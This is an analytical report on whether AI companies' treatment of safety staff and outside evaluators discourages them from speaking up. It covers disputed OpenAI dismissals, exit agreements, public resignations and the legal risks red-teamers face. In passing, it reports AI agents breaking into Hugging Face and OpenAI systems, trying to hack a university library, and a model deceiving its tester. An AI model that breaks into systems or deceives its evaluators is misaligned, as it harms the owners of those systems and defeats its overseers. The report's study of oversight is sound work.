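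Several facts favour the researchers. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, all three had pressed for models that humans can monitor, and Korbak received nothing in writing. Other facts favour OpenAI. It had invited METR in, it had a leak to investigate, and the disappearing messages made it harder to rule the three out. By the three researchers' own count, 394 employees had signed a petition for slower AI development that summer, and OpenAI could have chosen from among them if it had wanted to punish people for urging caution. The stated reasons differ for each researcher, perhaps because OpenAI was looking for excuses or perhaps because it had found three separate violations. The public evidence does not show which account is right.

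### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not publicly said which policies the three allegedly broke, what information they allegedly mishandled or who received it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. That is hard to reconcile with Korbak's account of the final meeting, where the only reason anyone mentioned was communication with METR.

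A company can have good reasons for saying so little. A full explanation might reveal the model design the company was trying to protect, expose private details about former employees, or weaken the company's position if they sue. But without one, outsiders can't check the company's account. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's report is a partial exception because METR published its own findings, though OpenAI decided which records METR could see.

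On 29 October, Casar and the other House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why doing so was a fireable offence. Their letter contained 11 sets of questions, including whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and complained that its 31 August reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the two employees' warnings about monitoring. OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly by the 13 November deadline, though it may have replied in private.

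The three researchers do not appear to have sued either. The lawsuits that followed concern what the agents did. Besides the California case, four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies in November under the state's unfair competition law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) lists further incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library. Either lawsuit could eventually make internal documents public, including some about how OpenAI treated staff who warned it.

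### Why either account could silence colleagues

If the three researchers are right, OpenAI fired people for doing work it had assigned them, and anyone with similar duties has reason to be careful.

Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues may be afraid because they don't know what the violation was. The three wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". An engineer who can't tell which conversation crossed it may cancel a call with METR, ask a lawyer before answering a simple question, or stop talking to outside researchers.

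The three researchers' account can deter colleagues from raising concerns even if those colleagues think OpenAI is probably telling the truth. The evaluator in the earlier worked case stops speaking up once the perceived chance of reprisal passes 2.75%. Suppose this evaluator gives the researchers' account a 25% chance of being true and OpenAI's a 75% chance. The evaluator puts the risk of reprisal for raising a concern at 10% if the researchers are right and 1% if OpenAI is right. The overall risk is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 1%, or 3.25%, so the evaluator stays silent. These figures are invented for illustration.

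The examination of personal phones may also discourage conversations that break no rule, since employees who believe an investigator could one day read their private chats have reason to avoid speaking frankly with anyone outside the company. OpenAI could reduce this fear without revealing anything about the case by giving staff examples of what they may share with an approved evaluator, and through which channel. The three researchers asked for clear rules of this kind, without which an engineer preparing for a call with METR has to guess what is allowed.

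### Earlier disputed dismissals

OpenAI had already faced a similar dispute that year. In January 2026 it fired Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of the rules for using its products. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that Beiermeister had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow erotic conversations. OpenAI said the reason for the firing was sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called that accusation false, while OpenAI said the departure was unrelated to any concern Beiermeister had raised. Outsiders could not see the evidence in this case either.

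Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024 resembles the later case more closely. Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. The company also fired Pavel Izmailov, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document that three outside researchers had received. According to *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, he also said that OpenAI would only have given him a warning if he had not written a memo about the company's poor security. OpenAI later told the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

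If Aschenbrenner's version is correct, the company used the document as grounds to discipline him but chose the punishment because of the memo. Mixed motives like these are especially hard to prove. They could also frighten people who have done little wrong, since most employees at a secretive company have probably broken some information rule. Someone who has forwarded the wrong file may decide it is unwise to become known as a critic.

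Google's disputes with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its AI ethics team, began with a 2020 paper they wrote with others about the risks of large language models. Google managers asked them to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru set conditions for staying. In December 2020 Google announced that it had accepted Gebru's resignation, but Gebru called it a firing. Mitchell then used automated scripts to search company email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, alleging that Mitchell had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company.

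Six of these eight people (Korbak, Wang, Balesni, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov and Mitchell) lost their jobs over alleged mishandling of information. The cases are a poor sample for judging whether such allegations are pretexts or how often AI companies retaliate. Journalists report a dismissal when the employee is a known critic. They seldom hear about safety researchers who complained and kept their jobs, or about engineers with no interest in safety who were fired for leaking. But colleagues mostly hear about the same cases, and may estimate their own risk from them.

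### What self-censorship looks like in safety work

People who do safety work have many chances to withhold something without lying. Evidence that they do so inside AI companies is limited, and much of it concerns what managers did to researchers' work.

| Form | Hypothetical example | Evidence from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten findings | An engineer mentions a failed test on a call but leaves it out of the written record | Inference |
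| Softened reports | "The model deceived its tester" becomes "the model gave inconsistent answers" | Managers' requests at Google; the rest is inference |
| Tests not run | An evaluator skips a test that might delay a release | Inference |
| Papers held back | A researcher shelves a paper on catastrophic risk | One former employee's account of OpenAI |
| Guarded answers to reviewers | An employee answers an auditor's exact question and volunteers nothing | Inference from audits in other industries |

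Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave the account of papers held back, also told Fortune that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Some researchers may have stopped writing papers they expected those staff to dislike.

There is a better-documented case of softening at Google. Reuters reported in December 2020 that the company had added an extra review for papers on sensitive topics. One manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone". A draft of their paper had warned that such systems could promote disinformation and unfair results, but the published version said they could promote accurate information and fairness. Managers did the censoring in this case, but researchers who have been through such a review may soften their next draft themselves to avoid another.

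The New York Times reports that staff asked for better monitoring before the Hugging Face breach, but executives chose speed. The monitoring gap came from a management decision that protecting staff from reprisal would not have changed.

Guarded answers have received the most systematic discussion, in a paper about outside reviews of whether AI companies follow their own safety policies. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) expect some employees to withhold or alter what they tell reviewers, perhaps because they fear retaliation from managers or peers, believe that nothing will change, or have money at stake. Homewood and colleagues cite a study which found that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward, and suggest that a model release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. For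 example, an engineer whose shares will gain value from a launch may not want to tell a reviewer about a skipped check.

Legal worries give employees another reason to say little. If a review shows that a company knew of a possible harm and did nothing, the record may help establish negligence in a later lawsuit. Employees who have signed confidentiality agreements may also fear that an honest answer would breach them. Suppose a reviewer asks whether OpenAI monitors its test environment, and an engineer there knows that the monitors were off for three weeks. The engineer could truthfully answer, "We have monitoring in place," without mentioning the three weeks.

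Outside reviews can also reveal employees' concerns. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told a reviewer about problems they had kept from senior managers. To encourage such disclosures, Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protections, and a clear explanation from management of what confidentiality agreements cover. They also propose bonuses for compliance.

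These suggestions are sensible, but they draw mostly on other industries, and some would be hard to apply at an AI company. Anonymity offers little protection when only two or three people understand a problem. Korbak was METR's technical contact, so OpenAI could have guessed the source of many details in METR's findings. A bonus that depends on the reviewer finding no violations would give staff another reason to hide them, so the company would have to reward disclosing a violation at least as well as a clean result.

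### The case for secrecy

AI companies do have secrets worth protecting. The most valuable are a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A thief who copied them would have the model without paying to develop it, and could try to remove its safeguards. Homewood and colleagues write that knowledge of how a company develops its models is also sensitive, and that theft of either could harm national security.

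People with legitimate access can cause a breach. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon's cloud business noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to break into the bank Capital One. Few reviewers would do this, but a company cannot always tell in advance which ones.

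In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the charge is true, OpenAI had good reason to be concerned about insiders, but the accused was not one of the three researchers, and secretly recording executives is very different from talking too freely to an evaluator whom the company had invited in.

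The dismissed researchers accept part of the argument for secrecy. They considered the leak about Astra harmful because it made it harder for companies to agree on limits for models that humans cannot monitor. They disagree with OpenAI about whether their own conversations were leaks.

Some security measures could protect employees as well as secrets. Homewood and colleagues suggest recording which files each reviewer opens, limiting access by role, and providing supervised rooms for reading sensitive documents. If Balesni had shared every document through a logged channel, the log could have shown whether the sensitive details had been removed. But a log also identifies any employee who tells an evaluator that a manager has misled it. Companies therefore have reason to log transfers of technical documents but let employees raise concerns with the evaluator confidentially.

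### The pacing letter as counter-evidence

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, so that safety work could catch up. They called this "pacing", a term Wang had coined. Of the signatories, 394 were from OpenAI, which makes it implausible that fear had silenced everyone there. Two years earlier, only 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had signed an open letter asking AI companies to tolerate criticism and not to retaliate.

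The dismissed researchers' own testimony supports this. Korbak and colleagues write that until October 2026 OpenAI's staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the company encouraged them to consult outside experts. Kokotajlo had described a very different company in 2024. OpenAI may have become more open after that, or some teams may have been more open than others. The three also had a reason to emphasise the earlier openness, since it made their dismissal look like a sudden change. But they were criticising the company at the time and had little to gain from flattering it.

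Signing a petition is much safer than reporting a fault, however. If OpenAI had been willing to punish five of the 394 signatories, each would have faced a risk of about 1.3%, low enough for the evaluator in the worked case to speak up. An engineer who reports a specific fault in a specific model doesn't share the risk with hundreds of others. The letter's demand was also less rebellious than it may sound, since by September some executives of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown too.

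A general appeal also discloses no confidential findings. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) described the 2024 letter as a call for transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details, and said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. An employee may therefore sign a letter about the pace of AI development without disclosing a recent failed test.

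Employees signed the pacing letter in July, so it also cannot show how they felt after the dismissals in October. It would be more useful to know whether OpenAI's staff have raised fewer specific concerns with METR and other evaluators since the dismissals, and whether those who stopped did so out of fear.

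## Leaving without saying why

An employee who has given up on raising a concern can still resign. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, compares these two responses when an organisation people depend on gets worse. Customers can buy elsewhere and employees can quit, which Hirschman called exit. Both groups can also complain and try to change the organisation, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

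Hirschman began by asking why Nigeria's railway stayed bad even though lorries competed with it for freight. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries. Managers could ignore the lost revenue because the state covered it. An AI company with plenty of investors and job applicants may be able to ignore a few resignations just as easily, especially if the people leaving don't say why.

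Oversight staff often find it easier to leave than to speak up, because rival companies, evaluators and governments want to hire them. Resigning requires no evidence and doesn't start an argument with a manager. But a good outside offer also makes speaking up less risky, since being fired does less harm to someone who can easily find another job. In the earlier worked case, halving the possible loss was enough to make the evaluator speak. People with good offers are therefore more likely to leave quietly when they think speaking up is futile, or when it would endanger something a new job can't replace, such as shares in the old company.

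Hirschman also pointed out that people can't escape a public harm by leaving the organization that causes it. A researcher who quits because a model could cause a catastrophe would still suffer from it if it happened, and so has a reason to keep speaking out after leaving.

### What keeps a departure quiet

Vested equity, meaning shares an employee has already earned, can give people a financial stake in a company long after they leave. Former staff of a private company can often sell their shares only when the company allows it. In July 2026, Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing" about his locked-up OpenAI shares, which made up a large part of his wealth. A former employee who holds such shares loses money if the company's reputation collapses, so the shares can discourage criticism even if nobody threatens to take them away.

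Two kinds of contract more directly restrict what people can say after they leave. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and relies only on public facts, while a confidentiality agreement forbids disclosing inside information, whether or not it is flattering. A confidentiality agreement may therefore stop an evaluator from publicly describing a safety test they saw a model fail, even if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement.

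People who leave also need references and future work. The field is small, and a researcher who moves to an outside evaluator may soon be asking their old employer for access to its models.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

From at least 2017, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (Scholl and a co-author, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. The clauses reproduced in the post required leavers to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever" and to accept liability for any damages a breach caused OpenAI. Staff who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity or the ability to sell it. One person who left while OpenAI was still a non-profit, and so had no shares, reported an agreement without this threat, which suggests the company added it later.

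OpenAI also gave some people little time to decide. The news site Vox, which obtained hundreds of pages of documents, found two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days. Former employees who asked for more time to get legal help met significant resistance. Because signers could not mention the agreement, outsiders could easily and wrongly assume they were silent because they were satisfied.

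Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. On 11 May he disclosed on LessWrong that the shares he was giving up made up about 85% of his family's net worth. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, cites press estimates that the shares were worth $1.7 million to $2 million. Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI. His refusal preserved that freedom, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still prevented him from revealing what he had seen there.

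Vox published its first report on the agreements on 17 May. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, according to AIWI, and the next day Sam Altman wrote that the company would not take back anyone's vested equity. He also said he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 with his signature on them, as Business Insider reported. The signature shows that Altman formally approved the documents, but not that he had read the relevant clause.

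On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and release past signers from it, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual. Its chief strategy officer apologised. If OpenAI's statement is accurate, it had never carried out its threat to cancel units, yet almost everyone who received the agreement seems to have signed it or kept quiet about refusing.

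Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people signed. Scholl and the co-author estimated that more than 500 might have, but they worked from an incomplete list of former staff and had no record of signatures. Only five people had publicly reported a release by then. That figure probably understates the number of releases, because at least one person who received the company's email hesitated to mention it, since the agreement itself was secret, and asked OpenAI for permission first. Some emails released people from the clause, but in others OpenAI said only that it did not intend to enforce the agreement.

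A comment under the post, apparently by METR's Beth Barnes, gives some idea of which restrictions mattered. Barnes had signed, but did not recall worrying about financial penalties and had assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was allowed. Barnes still felt unable to criticise AI companies frankly except to a few trusted people, and attributed this to confidentiality agreements, researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners, and the companies' informal power. A company could, for instance, become less willing to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues.

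If Barnes is right, abolishing non-disparagement clauses frees people to comment on public facts but leaves most of the pressure to stay quiet. However, this is one person's recollection, and Barnes, as the head of an evaluator, depends on AI companies more than most people who leave them do. Wanting to appear neutral is a chilling effect only if the researcher fears the consequences of seeming partisan.

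### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other earned benefits.
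2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, and let current and former staff raise concerns with the same bodies and the public if they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. One would expect people who feared reprisal to sign anonymously, and the letter says that some signatories did fear it.

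The fourth request was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right, and some of those secrets could be dangerous. He argued that AI companies had long tolerated public warnings from employees because those employees kept confidential information to themselves. If safety staff reserved the right to disclose it, he said, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and they would learn less about the models they were supposed to make safe.

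The letter partly answers Achiam's objection. The signatories agreed that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous process exists, they should use it first. Until then, the signatories wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. But the letter does not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, so employees would often have to judge that themselves. The objection is therefore a good reason to specify the fourth commitment more tightly, for example by having an independent body rule on whether the internal process has failed, but it has little force against the other three.

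### What leavers sign in 2026

The largest AI companies don't appear to publish their current exit agreements, so outsiders have to rely on policies and public statements. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Anthropic had included such clauses in its standard severance agreements. AIWI reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been removing them since June 2024, would not enforce the old ones, and would let anyone who had signed one say so.

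AIWI also cites the January 2026 AI Safety Index, in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies. One measure is whether a company has publicly said that its secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot stop staff from blowing the whistle about safety. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, and OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) scored 0. A zero means the company has disclosed no such protection, and its contracts could be milder or harsher than the score suggests.

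Confidentiality agreements are still normal. The law limits what they can forbid, but a departing researcher may not know where those limits are. The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI may also make people who leave interpret their obligations more cautiously.

### Departures from OpenAI's safety teams

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on the long-term safety of AGI and that about 16 remained. The "nearly half" in the headline of *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) comes from this estimate. Kokotajlo had left four months earlier, so he was partly relying on what others told him, and the total depends on whose work counts as AGI safety. Goldman names ten others who left, including the two heads of the Superalignment team, but does not say whether all ten were among the 30. The estimate excludes staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products.

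Even if the true figure was a little lower, the losses were probably unusual. With an annual turnover of 20%, a made-up but plausible rate, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, compared with the 14 that Kokotajlo's figures imply. But the number of departures can't show why people left. Kokotajlo described colleagues "individually giving up", which sounds more like futility than fear. Others may have followed a respected manager to a new company or left for better pay.

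Departures also change the group that remains. Suppose 12 of the original 30 were willing to press an unpopular objection, and nine of them were among the 14 who left. Only three of the remaining 16 would then be willing to object, a drop from 40% to 19%. This is Hirschman's railway problem in a small team. Those who stay may also adjust their opinions. Kokotajlo warned that the majority and people's incentives shape which views count as reasonable inside a company.

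This does not have to be permanent. OpenAI hired many people after 2024, and hundreds of its employees signed the pacing letter. People who leave can also improve oversight from elsewhere. Daniel Ziegler, who signed the Right to Warn letter, had left OpenAI in 2021. He worked at Redwood Research and METR before joining a team at Anthropic that tests the company's alignment work.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

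Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly, and that both were racing to build AI that could improve itself.

Coxon worked on pre-training, not oversight. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it do so. His warning therefore disclosed no failed test or hidden fault. An evaluator who resigned over such a problem would face a much greater legal risk in describing it.

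Two of Coxon's colleagues supported him publicly while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were, the more they worried. Nolan (2026) reported both posts in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

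These endorsements are good evidence that senior safety staff at Anthropic could discuss extinction in public, and Hubinger's remark about the missing plan was real criticism. They are weaker evidence about whether a junior evaluator could safely publicise a fault in a model about to ship. Anthropic had long warned that AI was dangerous. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree".

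Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). By 13 September, paddo put the total at 169 million views, 28 times as many as the post in which Jan Leike, one of the Superalignment team's leaders, explained why he left OpenAI in 2024. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development, although he had called for regulation before. Anthropic kept developing AI, and Amodei's reply came with a plan to continue.

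Kokotajlo reached a much smaller audience but got a concrete result, since OpenAI changed its exit terms 12 days after his comment about the shares. He had exposed a specific practice that was hard to defend and the company could end by deleting a clause, while Coxon was asking companies to leave a race that each believed its rivals would continue.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. Mills does not report their value, but Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that Nolan says could approach $2 trillion. A vesting date gives a worried employee a reason to stay, and probably to keep quiet, until it has passed. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI when he criticised it. Under the terms that Kokotajlo refused, Coxon could have lost those shares for his criticism. His willingness to speak is therefore a small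 sign that OpenAI's reversal has lasted.

Someone who says why they are leaving also gives up access to the models and any influence over colleagues, and may worry about finding another job. The people who signed the Right to Warn letter by name seem to have managed well. According to AIWI, Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton run AI research organisations, William Saunders and Ziegler work at Anthropic, and Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind. But all of them were sought-after researchers, and nobody can trace the careers of the six who signed anonymously. Saunders could also criticise OpenAI and then join a competitor, which may be harder for someone who, like Coxon, has condemned both companies.

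## Legal and commercial risks to outside auditors and red-teamers

An AI company can close an outside tester's account, sue the tester, or refuse to cooperate again. Independent red-teamers usually test a released product as ordinary customers, without asking the developer, so they worry most about the terms of service and the law. An evaluator such as METR tests by agreement with the developer, which removes most of the legal risk but makes the evaluator depend on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model.

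### Account suspension

AI companies' terms of service generally forbid users from making a model produce hateful, dangerous or deceptive material. Red-teamers have to try to do this to find out whether the safeguards work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research.

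Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended researchers' accounts most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's 23 authors, who had investigated whether its images plagiarised other people's work. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

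Researchers often use one account for several projects, so one provocative test can endanger all of them. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who try a method only after someone else has used it without being punished. Some study text when disturbing images would reveal more. Others finish the work but show it only to a few personal contacts, because they don't know how the company would react to publication. Only three of the seven developers whose policies the paper compares had any visible process for appealing a suspension.

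Much of this research concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and run on their own computers, where an account ban could not stop them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three assessments that METR made without the developer's involvement, all on downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR probably chose these models more for access than out of fear, but in both cases outsiders could most freely test the models whose developers had given up control over who ran them.

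### Computer-misuse and copyright law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime, and grounds for a lawsuit, to use a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorisation. If a website's terms of service define what users are authorised to do, a researcher who breaks those terms could in theory be committing a crime.

Courts have made auditors less likely to face liability under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for breaking a website's terms. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers wanted to create false accounts to test websites for discrimination, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a site's terms would not by itself violate the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* the following year, the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not violated the Act when he searched a licence-plate database in exchange for a bribe, because he was entitled to use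 the database. But the court did not decide whether a contract could ever set the limits of authorisation.

In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Its definition covers finding and fixing security flaws, and it is not clear that a chatbot giving racist advice counts as one. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing. In 2024 OpenAI argued in court that the New York Times had in effect hacked ChatGPT when it tested the product for a copyright lawsuit. Red-teamers are therefore unlikely to be prosecuted for ordinary tests, but they may need legal advice to be sure.

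Copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A developer could argue that its safeguards are such measures and that a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats them, counts as bypassing them. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption for testing generative AI, but it refused in October 2024. It reasoned that their difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms and that an exemption would not solve them. This reasoning gives researchers some reassurance about Section 1201, but they still have no explicit protection.

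### Illegal material

Some tests can produce material that it is a crime to create or possess, the clearest example being child sexual abuse imagery. A red-teamer who tests whether an image generator will make such imagery could commit a serious offence if it does. The developer's permission offers little protection because, as Longpre and colleagues note, a company's promise not to sue does not stop the state from prosecuting.

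Careful testers therefore have good reason not to investigate the question, even though the public would want to know the answer. In November 2025 the British government proposed a law that would let authorised AI developers and child-protection organisations run these tests. Such a scheme solves the problem for approved bodies, but an independent researcher who finds the same fault by accident remains at risk and may hesitate to report it.

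### What auditors said about legal exposure

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for auditing them. The interviewees worked for 24 organisations, including technology companies, universities, newsrooms, charities and government agencies. The researchers started with their professional contacts, who sometimes referred them to others. They held 27 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, 22 in North America and five in Europe. They asked which tools people used and what got in their way, then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

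Some auditors who collect their own evidence, for example by scraping websites or asking users to donate data, feared that a platform might call this unauthorised access. A journalist complained about "how much lawyering I need to even get one tool off the ground". An auditor at a civil society group thought companies had mostly refrained from retaliating so far, but would retaliate more once audits became threatening enough.

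One precedent dates from 2021, when Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were using a browser extension called Ad Observer to study political advertising on its platform. Facebook initially implied that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission had required this, but backed away from that claim when the Commission said otherwise.

The same civil society auditor said organisations often asked what liability an audit would create, and that some hired outside contractors to avoid that liability. Contracting out moves the legal risk to auditors who may have less money to defend themselves.

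The study is good evidence that these fears exist and that auditors spend time and money because of them. It can't show how common the fears are, because the interviewees were not a random sample, the questions were mainly about tools, and every quotation in the passage on retaliation comes from the journalist or the civil society auditor. The paper also describes criminal liability for breaking terms of service as a current danger, without discussing how far *Van Buren* had reduced it. But auditors who overestimate that danger will still avoid tests that might break those terms.

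Several interviewees were wary of official access as a solution. Platforms often ask auditors to explain in advance what they want to study, which gives platforms a chance to refuse or prepare. One interviewee said companies usually let in people "willing to say nice things". The journalist would have preferred an exemption from the computer-misuse law to the data access that EU law was about to require, expecting platforms to make that access useless.

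### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test their released models in good faith. Both would cover tests for any model behaviour that the usage policy forbids, including bias and hateful output as well as security flaws.

Under a legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to sue researchers. It would treat their research as authorised under computer-misuse law, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbade the tests. If somebody else sued a researcher, the company would state publicly that the research was done in good faith. In return, researchers would report faults promptly, protect users' data, avoid disrupting the service, and normally keep faults secret for an agreed period, often 90 days.

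A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, and would reinstate those it suspended by mistake. Universities or non-profits could approve applicants and take responsibility for any misuse, which would prevent the company from admitting only friendly researchers. Alternatively, the company could keep control of access but run a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers.

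A criminal could falsely claim to be a researcher. This would gain them little under the legal promise, because protection would depend on what they had actually done, which they would have to justify afterwards. Account suspensions are harder to handle, since a company has to decide whether to suspend an account while the suspicious activity is happening. The appeals process would reverse a mistaken suspension only after the researcher had lost some working time.

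The most important detail of a safe harbour is who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research but reserved that decision for themselves. A researcher about to publish findings that would embarrass either company would have had to trust that company to judge fairly.

The evidence for the proposal came from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues. They acknowledge that this left out people who had decided against safety research, perhaps because of the legal uncertainty. The paper may therefore miss the researchers who were most strongly deterred, but its authors were also campaigning for a reform and had reason to emphasise the problem. They note that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly, but that many researchers were still tentative about testing its models.

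### Changes since 2024

After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which connects businesses with security researchers, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. A standard text saves researchers from interpreting a new policy for every company, but it helps only where the developer has adopted it.

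The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow conditions much like those in the 2024 proposal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The code is voluntary, however, and signatories still choose which evaluators qualify.

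American policy has moved mainly towards invited auditors. In 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge helps an organisation such as METR, but it doesn't protect an artist or graduate student who tests a product without an invitation.

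### METR's terms at OpenAI

Evaluators who work by invitation can't publish everything they see. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved are allowed to know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. These precautions make developers more willing to share secrets, but few colleagues can then check the work.

Developers usually choose their evaluators too, and often pay them. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, environmental auditors reported pollution more truthfully when factories no longer chose or paid them. METR avoids part of this problem by relying on donations and refusing payment for its assessments, although it accepts free access and computing credits. It used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation.

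*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of that investigation. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The company could redact any non-public information, but METR could describe the terms and tell readers whether it thought anything important was missing.

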